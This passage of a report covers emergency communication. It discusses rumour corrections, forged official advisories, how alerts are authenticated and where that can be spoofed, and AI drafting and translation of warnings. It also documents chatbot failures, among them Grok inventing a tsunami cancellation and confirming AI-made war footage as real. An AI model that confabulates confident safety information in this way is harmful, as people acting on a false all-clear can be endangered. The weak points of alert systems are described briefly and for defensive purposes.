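The choice is harder for a county when few people have seen the rumour. Suppose that 500 of a county's 50,000 residents have seen one and 50 of them believe it. The county sends every resident a correction, which persuades 25 of the believers. But the correction also introduces the rumour to the other 49,500 residents, and if one in 500 of them comes to believe it, the county has 99 new believers. If 20,000 residents had already seen the rumour and one in ten believed it, the same correction would remove 1,000 believers and add 60. At these invented rates, a county-wide correction reduces the number of believers only once about 1,900 people have seen the rumour. Until then, staff can reply directly under the posts and keep a draft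 correction ready.

This sum treats all rumours as equally dangerous, but some can kill within the hour. During the 2018 floods in Kerala, India, a false story spread on WhatsApp that a dam was about to burst. Ryan (2026) writes in *Disaster disinformation is bulldozing the community trust we rely on* that fleeing householders clogged the roads and emergency operations stopped. Nearly 500 people died in the floods, and she reports that people attributed some of the deaths to how residents and agencies responded to false information. That link is weak, but an agency that hears such a rumour from even one caller should phone the dam's operator and publish the answer immediately.

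### Writing the correction and getting it heard

On its rumour page, FEMA pairs each rumour with the facts and tells readers where to find help. The page also helps people who never visit it, because call-takers, reporters and volunteers can all copy the same wording. For example, FEMA explained there that the $750 was a grant for urgent needs and that survivors might qualify for more.

The Virginia guide recommends an order from *The Debunking Handbook* (2020): state the fact, warn about the myth, explain how it misleads, and repeat the fact. For the $750 claim, a correction might read: "The $750 payment is a grant. Some posts wrongly call it a loan. They may be confusing it with the separate loans the government offers after disasters. You do not normally have to repay the grant, and you can apply today." The correction needs the word "normally" because people whose insurance later covers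 the same costs may have to return aid. Saying "never" would be false, and anyone spreading the rumour could point that out.

According to *Tactical Responses to False and Misleading Information*, current research indicates that giving a correction at all matters far more than its format. Researchers once worried that repeating a falsehood to correct it would strengthen it. *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain in which fact-checks reduced false beliefs, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. However, participants answered survey questions and did not have to decide within minutes whether to leave home. The evidence therefore applies better to rumours about aid, which survivors may weigh for days, than to rumours about an approaching wave or a failing dam.

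Staff can write some corrections in advance. Rumors that officials are checking citizenship at shelters are common after disasters, so a county can prepare its answer and graphic before the season starts. The guide also recommends that agencies publish what they know early, say that it may change, and date every post. Without a date, an announcement that a road is open becomes false once the road floods.

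Some people will not accept a correction from the agency accused in the rumour. After the 2023 Maui wildfires, social media accounts claimed that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. The claim revived traumatic memories of colonisation, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026). Anyone who already believed that FEMA wanted the land was unlikely to trust its denial. A church, a neighbourhood association or a local doctor might be more persuasive, if the agency has found them beforehand and gives them all the same wording.

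After the emergency, staff should compare when each rumour appeared, when they noticed it, when they answered it, and whether the number of calls about it then fell. They need better monitoring if they took six hours to notice a rumour, but may only need a quicker sign-off if the six hours passed between noticing it and answering.

### Teaching people to recognise a type of falsehood

Prebunking means teaching people to recognise a type of falsehood before they meet it. *Prebunk* (2026), published in September by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, did this for a wave of fake state weather alerts. Each post showed an AI-generated map of one state with a dramatic radar image and the names of its main cities. The posts warned of flash floods and power cuts and gave sensible tips, such as charging devices and avoiding flooded roads. The makers reused the same text and changed only the state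 and its cities. A map of Indiana showed what looked like a hurricane, and a Florida post appeared when forecasters expected no hurricane there.

None of the posts gave a date, so they would look urgent whenever someone saw them. They also did not mention how the storm would move through neighbouring states. Checking for a date is worth teaching because anyone can do it in a second and a real warning always has a time. The check won't work for long against someone who reads the same advice and adds a date.

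Ryan urges emergency agencies to prebunk. She reports that "passive" methods, such as social media posts and warnings from a spokesperson, reduced belief in and sharing of false content by 33%, and "active" ones, such as games and workshops, by 75%. She attributes both figures to Traberg and colleagues (2022), but the title of that paper, *Psychological Inoculation against Misinformation: Current Evidence and Future Directions*, suggests a review, so the figures may come from different experiments. The 33% resembles a result in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden and colleagues, 2017). In that study, telling Americans how strongly climate scientists agree raised their estimates of the agreement, but then showing them a misleading petition cancelled the effect. A brief warning before the petition preserved about a third of the effect, and a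 detailed one about two-thirds. The study measured what people thought scientists believed, not whether they shared a rumour or obeyed an evacuation order.

Prebunking can also make people distrust true reports. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed earlier experiments with two prebunking games and found that players became more inclined to call news false, whether it was true or not. An agency should therefore teach a narrow test, such as "our warnings always give a time and an expiry", instead of telling people to be suspicious of what they see online.

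### Forged officials and documents

The September posts imitated weather alerts, but other fakes have impersonated a particular police force or governor. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, an AI-generated video showed a false press conference by the Australian Federal Police. Ryan cites a Guardian report with the phrase "a deepfaked Guardian video" in its title, so the fake seems to have used the newspaper's name as well. She thinks Australia's emergency agencies are not ready for this kind of fake. People look to press conferences after an attack to learn whether the danger is over, so a forged one could send them back toward a gunman or keep them away from a safe route. Ryan does not report that anyone acted on the Bondi video.

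A false advisory in the name of Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves circulated on social media, announcing statewide restrictions on trail rides, horseback gatherings, bonfires and other large outdoor events from January 1, 2027. The document had state seals, agency identifiers, a forged signature and a QR code, according to Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media*, an entry in a register of AI incidents. The state's Department of Public Safety said the document had no legal authority and asked people not to share it or scan the code, and to check announcements through official state channels. SuperTalk Mississippi's *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (2026) reported the warning on December 2. That left residents almost a month before the supposed restrictions began, but a forged evacuation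 order would leave them only minutes.

AI has made such forgeries easier, but anyone could copy a seal or signature long before image generators existed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, someone circulated a letter with a forged version of the same governor's signature. The Jackson Free Press reported that his spokeswoman called it "absolutely fake" and told people to rely on the government's official websites.

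The advice to check official channels works well only if the agency posts every notice there. The Office of Governor Tate Reeves' *Governor Reeves Issues State of Emergency Ahead of Severe Winter Weather* (2026), issued in January, gave its date of issue and said that the declaration would last through at least January 27. If the state posts all its advisories like this on its website, no later than it sends them elsewhere, an advisory missing from the site is almost certainly false. Unlike a missing watermark, a missing notice is strong evidence, but only while the agency keeps the list complete and the site stays online.

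### How an official alert is authenticated

Emergency alerts on phones, radio and television are much better protected than a letter. In the United States, an alert reaches people in these steps.

1. A county, state or federal agency applies to FEMA for permission to send alerts. FEMA gives it a digital certificate, which ties a cryptographic key to that agency, and records the area and the kinds of alert it may use.
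2. An official writes the alert in software that stores it in the Common Alerting Protocol, an international standard format. The format has separate fields for the sender, the time sent, the hazard, the area, the instructions and the expiry time. Another field shows whether the message is real, an exercise or a test. Phones, broadcasters and road signs can all use the same message, so nobody has to retype it.
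3. The software signs the message with the agency's key. As with content credentials, the check fails if anyone changes the message afterwards.
4. FEMA's system checks the signature and the agency's permissions, and rejects the message if either is wrong.
5. Mobile networks receive the accepted alert from FEMA and broadcast it from their masts to compatible phones in the area. Radio and television stations collect it from a FEMA feed, and their equipment checks the signature again before it interrupts a programme.

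This chain has weak points near its end. Phones do not check alerts for a signature. In *This Is Your President Speaking*, Lee and colleagues (2019) used cheap radio equipment to imitate a mobile mast and make nearby phones display false alerts. Broadcasters still relay alerts to each other through an older system of unsigned coded tones. In 2013, hackers got into a Montana television station's alert equipment and announced that the dead were rising from their graves. Both attacks need specialised equipment or access to a station, whereas anyone can post a forged alert on Facebook.

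A valid signature shows who sent a message but doesn't show that the message is true. In 2018, an employee in Hawaii with valid credentials sent a false missile alert through the proper system, and the state took 38 minutes to send phones a correction. An attacker with stolen credentials could send a false alert in the same way. Agencies therefore need a second person to approve an alert when there is time, and a cancellation message ready to send.

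The signature covers only the original message. A screenshot is a new image that doesn't carry the signature, so a friend who receives it on WhatsApp cannot tell it from a forgery, and an image generator can copy the box and lettering exactly. Like recycled footage, a genuine screenshot can also mislead. If it hides the date, last year's evacuation order looks like today's.

Agencies should not ask people to stop sharing alerts, since a warning is more credible when it also comes from a friend. They can put the place, the time of issue and the expiry time in the visible text, so that these details survive in a screenshot. They can also include a short web address that lists current alerts, so that someone who receives the screenshot can look up the alert instead of studying the image.

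The calls and texts that many counties send through services such as CodeRED also lack some of this protection. They can arrive like any other call or text, and a scammer can fake the sender's number.

### Proof without special software

Residents and reporters can check most messages without cryptography if the agency has told them how in advance.

- One known address. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Phishing Attempt Impersonating MDEQ* tells businesses that all its genuine emails have the same ending. A county can do the same for its website and its social media accounts. Since a forger can fake a sender's address, people should type the known web address themselves instead of following a link.
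- A call-back number. People should take the number from the agency's website or an old bill, never from the message they are checking. Reporters need a separate line that a person answers, because one journalist may pass the answer on to thousands of people.
- A consistent format. Each notice can have a serial number, a time of issue, an expiry time and the time of the next update. A forger can copy the layout, but anyone can look up "Notice 14" on the county's list and see whether the text matches.
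- A list of things the agency never does. When scammers sent Mississippians false traffic notices with a state logo and a QR code, the Department of Public Safety said that it never texts people to request payment or personal information. Someone reported the texts at about 10:30 a.m. and the warning went out at 11, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Text Scam Targets Mississippians With Fake MDPS Traffic Violation Collection Notices*.

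The public call-back line needs a recorded message that staff keep up to date, and it must be separate from the emergency number. In Kerr County, the two dispatchers were overloaded, and every resident who called them to ask whether an alert was real would have delayed help for someone in the water.

These measures would have worked well against the Mississippi advisory, because residents had weeks to look it up. They help less with a false tsunami warning, because people on a beach should usually move to high ground before they check it.

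### Too few staff and too little trust

Many counties have nobody whose main job is any of this. When Hurricane Helene hit Rutherford County, North Carolina, the emergency manager asked Kerry Giles, the public transit director, to answer phones at the operations centre, deal with the media and tell residents about rescues and supplies. A tree had fallen on her house and others had blocked her in. Long reports that within hours the county's 911 operators had received more than 500 requests about missing people. Someone with Giles's duties cannot also rate hundreds of Reddit claims for believability.

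Counties may soon have to do more of the work themselves. In October 2026 the head of FEMA told states to prepare to handle disasters on their own, according to *'Batshit Insane'* (2026) from Common Dreams, an outlet openly hostile to the policy. If FEMA also did less to answer rumours, each state would have to write its own corrections to claims that circulate nationally. States could share the drafting, since a rumour about citizenship checks needs much the same answer in Georgia as in Tennessee.

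A small county has few staff, so it should start with what it can finish before the storm: set up one web page for all notices, draft a dozen corrections, and list local people who have agreed to pass them on. Two named deputies should know how to publish on the page in case the storm keeps the usual person from doing it. Monitoring is easier to hand to someone outside the disaster area, such as a neighbouring county or a state office, because it needs only an internet connection. Local staff can then spend their time on the few claims that need local knowledge.

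Distrust of government is harder to fix, because authentication only protects people who trust an agency from impersonators. Proof that a letter really comes from FEMA doesn't help a Maui resident who believes that FEMA takes the homes of people who apply for aid, and may even give them a reason to throw the letter away.

*Tactical Responses to False and Misleading Information* advises agencies to build trust "under blue skies", by regularly providing accurate information when there is no emergency. This takes time, and the guide cites no trial that measures how much it helps. Agencies also earn trust by how they act after an emergency. If applicants on Maui receive their aid and keep their homes, they can tell their neighbours, who will trust their word more than a signature on an official message.

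## Using AI to write and translate warnings

People who trust an official message can act on it only if it arrives in time and they understand it. At Oroville, the lack of a prewritten message delayed the warning by 15 to 20 minutes while the spillway eroded. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that emergency managers also tend to use jargon and leave out information. A language model can turn rough notes into plain sentences in seconds and translate them almost as fast. Most emergency management agencies do not let their staff use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that many people in state and local agencies are probably already using it. Rules for using it safely may therefore do more good than a ban that staff ignore.

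### What a good warning contains

*Harnessing AI with Emergency Alerts and Warnings*, by the consultancy Guidehouse, describes a drafting test in which a language model was instructed to include the standard elements of a warning (source, hazard, place, time and action) and stay within the length limits of the American alert systems. Those limits are 90 characters for a basic phone alert, 360 for a longer version, and 1,800 characters or two minutes of audio for a radio or television message.

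Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, give an example of a weak alert, taken from a simulated train derailment in an imaginary county. It announces a "LVL 3 HAZMAT INCIDENT" at a railway milepost and sets up an "ERZ" covering "sectors 7A & 7B". Everyone in the ERZ must "initiate SIP protocols". SIP stands for "shelter in place", but a resident who does not know that has to work out what to do from the later instruction not to evacuate. A clearer version could read:

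> Riverside County Emergency Management: A derailed train is leaking toxic ammonia gas. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, go indoors now. Do not drive away. Shut doors and windows and turn off fans and air conditioning. Stay inside until we tell you it is safe. Sent 8:15 AM, Sept. 17. Next update by 8:45 AM.

This has 322 characters, so it fits the longer phone format. For the 90-character format, the county could send "Toxic gas north of Hwy 54, west of I-49. Go indoors now. Do not drive. Riverside County". That leaves no room for the time.

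The rewrite also changed the content. It made the zone's boundary exact, where the original placed the zone "generally" north of one road and west of the other, and it added the advice about fans and the promise of an update at 8:45. Each change may be sensible, but someone at the county has to confirm it. A language model asked to make an alert clearer can make similar changes without pointing them out.

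### How well language models draft warnings

The largest dataset for training models to write warnings is mostly AI-written. *CrisiText* (2025) used the model GPT-4o-mini to write 100,000 English warnings for events in nearly 18,000 crisis scenarios. These warnings follow expert advice on tone and FEMA's safety guidance. The model also wrote 300,000 deliberately bad warnings, with a poor tone, poor instructions or both. Developers can pair the good and bad warnings to train a model to repair weak drafts as well as write new ones.

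In *CrisiLangs*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) had native speakers translate 1,000 of the good warnings, which two crisis communication experts had reviewed, into Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 80% of the material in all five languages. On 100 test events, they compared its messages with the reference warnings using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raised the score from 0.211 to 0.331. Before this training, the model also wrote messages that were too short, using just over half of the 300 characters allowed.

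In a second test, native speakers chose between three versions of each message. The versions differed only in "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model varies its wording. Speakers of all five languages most often preferred messages written at low temperatures. Low temperatures also suit warnings because residents benefit from seeing the same phrase each time.

These results show that a small model can learn the style of a warning. They are weak evidence that it writes better warnings than an emergency manager, because Gonella and colleagues did not compare its warnings with any written by emergency managers. A message can also overlap closely with the reference and still name the wrong road. Only one person per language judged each set of messages, and nobody had to act on them.

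### Whether people trust a warning that AI wrote

Most of the experimental evidence on trust concerns political text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the text, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports another experiment, in which people rated a news article about a proposed policy as less accurate if it carried an AI label, though the label did not change their support for the policy.

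Leaving home because of a flood warning is a much bigger step than changing an opinion, and neither experiment tested whether anyone would do it. A flood warning also carries the name of an agency, which may matter more to readers than whether a person or an AI chose the words.

A University of Texas study came closer to the real setting by surveying Austin residents who spoke Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese or Korean about emergency preparedness, government and AI, then comparing their engagement with messages written by people and by AI. Atkinson, one of the researchers, told Texas Connect (2025) that trust in AI "is not uniform across populations". The city had warned the team that some communities trust institutions less, and the team had difficulty recruiting participants. Those who took part may therefore have been more trusting than their neighbours.

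An agency gains little by adding "written by AI" to a short alert. The label takes up space and gives people one more thing to think about before they act. The agency can instead explain on its website how it uses AI and name the official responsible for each alert. European law requires disclosure of AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

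### Translating weather alerts

An estimated 26 million people in the United States have limited ability to understand English, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by GAO, the federal government's audit office. The National Weather Service sends all its phone alerts in English and Spanish. State and local governments, whose alerts may include evacuation orders, sent most of theirs in English only between December 2019 and December 2024. Nearly all of the 11 people who died in flooded New York basements during the remnants of Hurricane Ida were of Asian descent, according to an NBC report quoted in National Weather Service slides (2024). Living in basements put them in danger whatever language they spoke, so it is unclear how many of them a translated warning would have saved.

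The service began its AI translation programme in 2021. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where bilingual forecasters had long translated hurricane products by hand. Software from the company LILT drafted each translation and learned from the forecasters' corrections. It also stored the sentences they had approved and reused them when the same English sentence appeared again.

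| Product | Time by hand | Time in 2022 | Time in 2023 | Match with forecasters' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical weather outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 2–3 minutes | 65% (estimated) before training, 99% in 2023 |
| Public advisory on a storm | 45–60 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 5–7 minutes | 65% (estimated) before training, 99% in 2023 |

The time savings are large, but the 99% measures how closely the software's suggestions matched the text the forecasters finally approved. It is not an accuracy rate for automatic translation, because a forecaster who accepted a mistake would raise the score.

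Urgent warnings can go through a fully automatic translation mode. LILT does not calculate its score for these translations because no person edits the text, and the programme has no equivalent score for them, although they need one most. MeriTalk reports that AI has cut translation times to about a minute. In January 2026, GAO found that the weather service had not documented measurable performance goals for the project.

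The weather service has a separate, untrained model translate each message back into English and compares the result with the original. This lets staff who speak only English look for errors, but the automatic scores can mislead them. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues give the example of the phrase "Tropical Weather Outlook". The software's Spanish version was identical to the human translation, but the model translated it back as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics", which scored 0.723 out of 1 on COMET, a measure of similarity in meaning. The French version differed from the human translation but scored 0.942. Both scored in the range for bad translations on BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, partly because the phrase is so short.

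Human translators make mistakes too. When LILT's linguists checked about 44,000 sentences based on San Juan's earlier translations, they removed more than 9,000 problems such as inconsistent phrasing and outdated terms. Many came from minor human errors or changes in the office's preferences. Even a correct word can be unfamiliar to some Spanish speakers. San Juan's forecasters used "tronada" for a thunderstorm, but Cubans and Mexicans did not recognise it, so the national model now uses "tormenta" or "tormenta eléctrica".

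Omissions are harder for readers to notice than odd words, because a translation can read smoothly with a sentence missing. The weather service warns in a translated disclaimer that there may be errors and omissions, and that the English text is always the authorised version. The disclaimer protects the agency more than it helps someone who cannot read English.

Social media platforms can mistranslate a correct warning after an agency posts it. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted in Spanish about "marejada ciclónica", meaning storm surge. Facebook's automatic translation showed English speakers "cyclonic dizziness". Posting the official English and Spanish side by side would give readers less reason to rely on Facebook's translation.

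The programme has also proved fragile. The translation contract expired in March 2025, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026), and the service stopped translating its alerts. Eos' *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025) reports that the service expected to resume translations by April 28. A library of fixed translations would remain available during such a gap. Federal rules will require mobile carriers to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages from 2028.

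Templates are also the safer choice for less widely used languages. Gonella and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Ticona and Anastasopoulos in 30 languages, in which machine translation of crisis text was substantially worse for languages with little training data and when translating out of English. Translations also need a length check. The Greek warnings in *CrisiLangs* average 331 characters, compared with 269 for the English ones, so an English alert that just fits the 360-character limit may not fit in Greek.

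Good translation can still leave people with practical problems. *La Voz de la Experiencia*, from the Natural Hazards Center, describes interviews with 25 Spanish speakers in the Tampa Bay area a year after Hurricane Milton. Many had felt unprepared despite recent efforts to provide weather information in Spanish, because translation often did not address their past experience or the practical barriers they faced.

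### The "sting jet" and the invented towns

Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast in October 2026, killing at least four people and cutting power to 900,000 customers, according to EMS1's *Hurricane Isaias kills at least 4, knocks out power to 900,000* (2026). A county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate graphic, made with an AI chatbot, of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, told Bittle that the manager wanted local partners to focus on the risk in his county. The chatbot "did what he wanted it to do", she said, "but it was not meteorologically accurate".

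A sting jet is a narrow stream of very strong wind that descends in some fast-developing storms, usually outside the tropics. A meteorologist would therefore probably have questioned the graphic at once. One did question it, but only after the manager had published it without first calling the local weather office. There is no report that anyone moved to the wrong place because of the graphic.

Duggins (2026) reported in *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates* that, before landfall, Mobile County's emergency manager had told residents to get updates from a trusted source such as the National Weather Service. The advice was sound, but it assumed that official sources check their own material. Residents had no reason to doubt a graphic from a county official.

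The weather service's office in Missoula, Montana, made a similar mistake in January 2026, when it posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho on a map that included "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod", two towns that do not exist. A spokeswoman said the office had used AI to create the base map, according to Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’*. The post went up on a Saturday and came down on Monday, the day The Washington Post asked about it. Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* describes the replacement as apparently still AI-generated, though with fewer errors.

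Nobody had compared the place names with a real map, which a forecaster who knew the area could have done in seconds. John Sokich, who worked at the weather service for 45 years, told Mellen that its policy is to label experimental products, so the office seems to have missed that step too. The forecast was for fairly mild winds and did little harm. But if a flood map had the same errors, a resident who could not find their town might conclude they were outside the danger area.

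The survey *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (2025) suggests that detailed generated images of an impending disaster could make alerts clearer and more vivid. But people could easily mistake an official picture of a street under water for a photograph of a flood that has already happened, and rumour-spreaders could reuse it. Agencies already have accurate maps, and generating new versions changes how they look but introduces errors.

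### Two false alarms that did not involve AI

On January 13, 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced missile drill. The Federal Communications Commission found in its 2018 report on the false alert that the recorded drill message said "exercise" but also "this is not a drill". A warning officer thought the threat was real, chose the live alert from a menu and clicked to confirm. The software showed the same confirmation prompt for tests and real alerts, and the agency did not require a second person to approve the message.

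The alert was a well-written template that named the threat and the place and told people to seek shelter immediately. Its clear wording made the false message more convincing. Staff cancelled the alert within minutes, which stopped further transmissions but did not tell people who had already received it that no missile was coming. The agency had no correction ready, which helps explain why it took 38 minutes to send one.

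On January 9, 2025, Los Angeles County meant to send an evacuation warning to people near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge, but the alert went to nearly 10 million residents. A correction followed about 20 minutes later. According to *Sounding the Alarm* (2025), a report by Representative Robert Garcia, staff had selected the right area, but the location data did not reach the alert system, probably because of a network fault.

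The Los Angeles message gave the location only as "in your area", without naming the fire or a neighbourhood. If it had named West Hills, a family 40 miles away in Long Beach could have seen immediately that something was wrong. Naming the place in the text therefore protects people even when the targeting fails. A second reader might not have caught the technical fault, but could have asked which area the warning covered.

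### A procedure for drafting and approval

AI is most useful for warnings before an emergency, when staff have time to correct what it writes. The failures above suggest the following procedure:

1. Write fixed templates for the likely local hazards, in every language the area needs, and have native speakers test them. Before a tropical storm in August 2023, staff at Alert SouthBay, a programme covering 15 cities near Los Angeles, spent days on this kind of preparation, as Hagerty, in *Inside the Unregulated Patchwork*, describes.
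2. Copy the hazard, place and times from the official forecast or the commander at the scene. Do not let the model supply them. In a test by Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, an AI assistant without access to official alerts gave falsely reassuring answers in 26 of 69 cases where an alert was active. With the alerts and the same neutral instructions, it gave none.
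3. Check whether the source message is real or a test. Fadurudeen also found the system treating weather service test messages as real alerts.
4. Use maps from the weather service or the county's mapping office, never generated ones.
5. Have a named person who did not write the draft compare each place, number and instruction with the source. Record the name and the time.
6. Open a finished cancellation message before sending the alert, with the same area and channels already selected.
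7. After sending, check a phone inside the area and one outside it.

Some emergencies, such as an ammonia leak in a county that has never had one, will not fit a template. A model can then draft the message from the commander's notes, but the reviewer has more to check because the wording is new.

### How long a review should take

Reviewing warnings before they go out takes time. 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* reports that the crime-alert app Citizen had AI send first notifications before staff had seen them, and quotes one source as saying, "Speed was the name of the game". Staff then added context or removed private information, but users had already received the original.

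The right length for a review depends on how quickly the danger is approaching. Suppose that a flood threatens 10,000 people and that one draft in 50 contains an error that would send half of them the wrong way. If a reviewer catches 80% of these errors, review protects an average of 80 people per warning:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 80.

Suppose also that each minute of delay leaves another 100 people without enough time to escape. Review then does more good than harm only if it takes less than 48 seconds. If the flood is a day away and each minute of delay leaves only one more person without enough time, the review can take up to 80 minutes. All these rates are invented, and a county would have to estimate its own.

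During the pilot, San Juan forecasters had an hour to review translated hurricane products before the system sent them. A tornado warning delayed by an hour would be useless, so for fast hazards people should check the wording and translations in advance and leave only the place, time and instruction to enter during the emergency. A second person can check those details as the first enters them.

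Approval can be a small part of the delay in sending a warning. In Kerr County, by the sheriff's account, it took no more than a minute of the long wait for the flood message. Agencies should time each step in a drill before they blame approval for the delay. They should decide in advance what happens if the reviewer does not answer. For a flash flood, an agency could let the officer on duty send an approved template without the reviewer after 60 seconds. A message that AI has just written should still wait for a second person to read it, and the agency should call a backup reviewer at the same time as the first.

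## Chatbots that the public asks for emergency information

An agency can check every word of a warning, but many residents look for a second source before they act, and some now ask a chatbot. According to Michigan Public (2025), a June 2025 Reuters Institute report found that about 7% of people in the dozens of countries it covered used AI to get news. Chatbot makers had not shared data on how often people asked about current events.

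Some people act on chatbots' answers. *PSA* (Moon, 2026) reports that Google's chatbot Gemini apparently told a group of climbers that California's Mount Shasta would take them eight hours. They needed rescuing more than a day later. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) describes chatbots as the latest technology to lead to wilderness rescues. The climbers could have checked the estimate before setting out, but someone who asks about a tsunami may not have time to.

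### How a chatbot answers a question about a live event

An answer can draw on four things:

1. Model memory. A language model learns patterns from its training text, which ends before the model's release. An evacuation order issued this afternoon cannot be in it.
2. Web search. Many chatbots can turn a question into a search query, but they do not always run a search.
3. Retrieved text. The software adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input.
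4. Generated answer. The model writes new text from the question, the passages and its training. It may add links, but nothing guarantees that the linked pages support each sentence.

An AI search summary, such as Google's AI Overview, works in much the same way, but it appears above the links without the user asking for it.

Chatbots can make errors at every stage of answering a question. After US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, ChatGPT denied the capture, while Claude and Gemini reported it correctly, according to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. All three were free versions, which most people use. A chatbot that does search can still retrieve an old page, treat a rumour on social media as fact or link a true report to the wrong place.

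Chatbots answer much more accurately when they have direct access to the right records. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 156 questions about a wildfire database. No model answered more than 16% correctly without access to the database, but all six answered at least 88% correctly when they had a tool to query it.

Related material was less useful. In another task, the models forecast how many people would be working on a fire the next day. When given examples from similar fires, two models mostly copied the median of the examples, which did worse than assuming that staffing would not change. An emergency assistant therefore needs the evacuation order itself, because it may make a plausible guess if it has only articles about the fire.

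Chatbots are more dependable on general knowledge than on information that can change in minutes, such as whether a particular street must evacuate. In *DisastQA* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered roughly 90% to 96% of disaster questions correctly without any supporting text, depending on the type of disaster, and at least 99% with the right text. Advice on what to pack changes slowly, so a chatbot is a reasonable place to ask about it before an emergency.

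### A false tsunami cancellation and an old fire report

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula in July 2025, and authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. local time. That evening Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 because "data showed no significant waves". The centre kept the warning active until after 10:30 p.m., according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025).

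The false answer had the details that people look for in a real one, including the right agency and an exact time. But the waves did not reach Hawaii until later in the evening, so nobody could have known at 3:23 that they would be harmless. Four minutes after posting the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way, so two neighbours who asked the same question could have received opposite answers.

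Social media users also reported inaccurate safety information in Google's AI summaries. One critic got the summary by adding "+ai" to a search, so that example may not show what most people saw. Google responded that its search page now showed a dedicated alert for the event. An alert is better than a generated summary because it is less likely to contain made-up information.

At the same time, AI-generated videos of giant waves were drawing millions of views, according to *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (Beaty, 2025). Someone in Hawaii could have seen both a fake disaster and a false all-clear within minutes. The danger passed without major damage, and neither account mentions anyone who stayed on the coast because of a chatbot.

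A government chatbot limited to official pages avoids some of these errors, but it can still be out of date. In May 2025 California's fire agency, Cal Fire, launched a chatbot to provide "near-real-time emergency information" in 70 languages, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). That June, CalMatters reporters asked it about the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County. Its "latest" update was six days old and listed the fire as 50% contained, when firefighters had already contained 85% of it.

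The chatbot had no information about evacuation orders. When asked who issues them, it sometimes correctly answered law enforcement and sometimes said it did not know. Its answers also depended on a question's wording. "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" produced a list of supplies, but similar questions about a "go bag" produced only a link or a statement that it was unsure.

Cal Fire's deputy communications chief, Issac Sanchez, told CalMatters that if a fire had no evacuation orders, the chatbot should answer that "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident". That would be a good answer if the chatbot had just checked the orders, but if it had no access to them, the answer could persuade someone to stay in a house they had been ordered to leave.

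### Asking a chatbot whether footage is real

People also use chatbots to check what they see online. On X, anyone can tag Grok under a post and receive a public reply. In *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation, analysed about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the war in June 2025. Nearly half concerned misinformation and verification.

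An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views, and Grok replied to 312 questions about it. Before a community note appeared, 31% of the replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% said the damage was real but at a different airport. Grok sometimes contradicted itself within the same minute. Its replies became more accurate after people had checked the video and added the note, which 67 replies cited.

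Accurate news reports can also lead a chatbot to accept a fake. When users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok answered that it appeared to be real and cited reports from CNN and other reliable outlets. Those reports showed that strikes had happened, but they were not evidence that the video showed one.

Grok made similar mistakes during the war that began on February 28, 2026. Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged people to use Grok to fact-check posts. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that Grok said a fire at Glasgow's Central Station was in Tel Aviv. It also misidentified genuine footage of burning drainage canals in Tehran as a 2017 wildfire in California. Users supplied footage of the California fire for comparison, and X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer, but it repeated the error.

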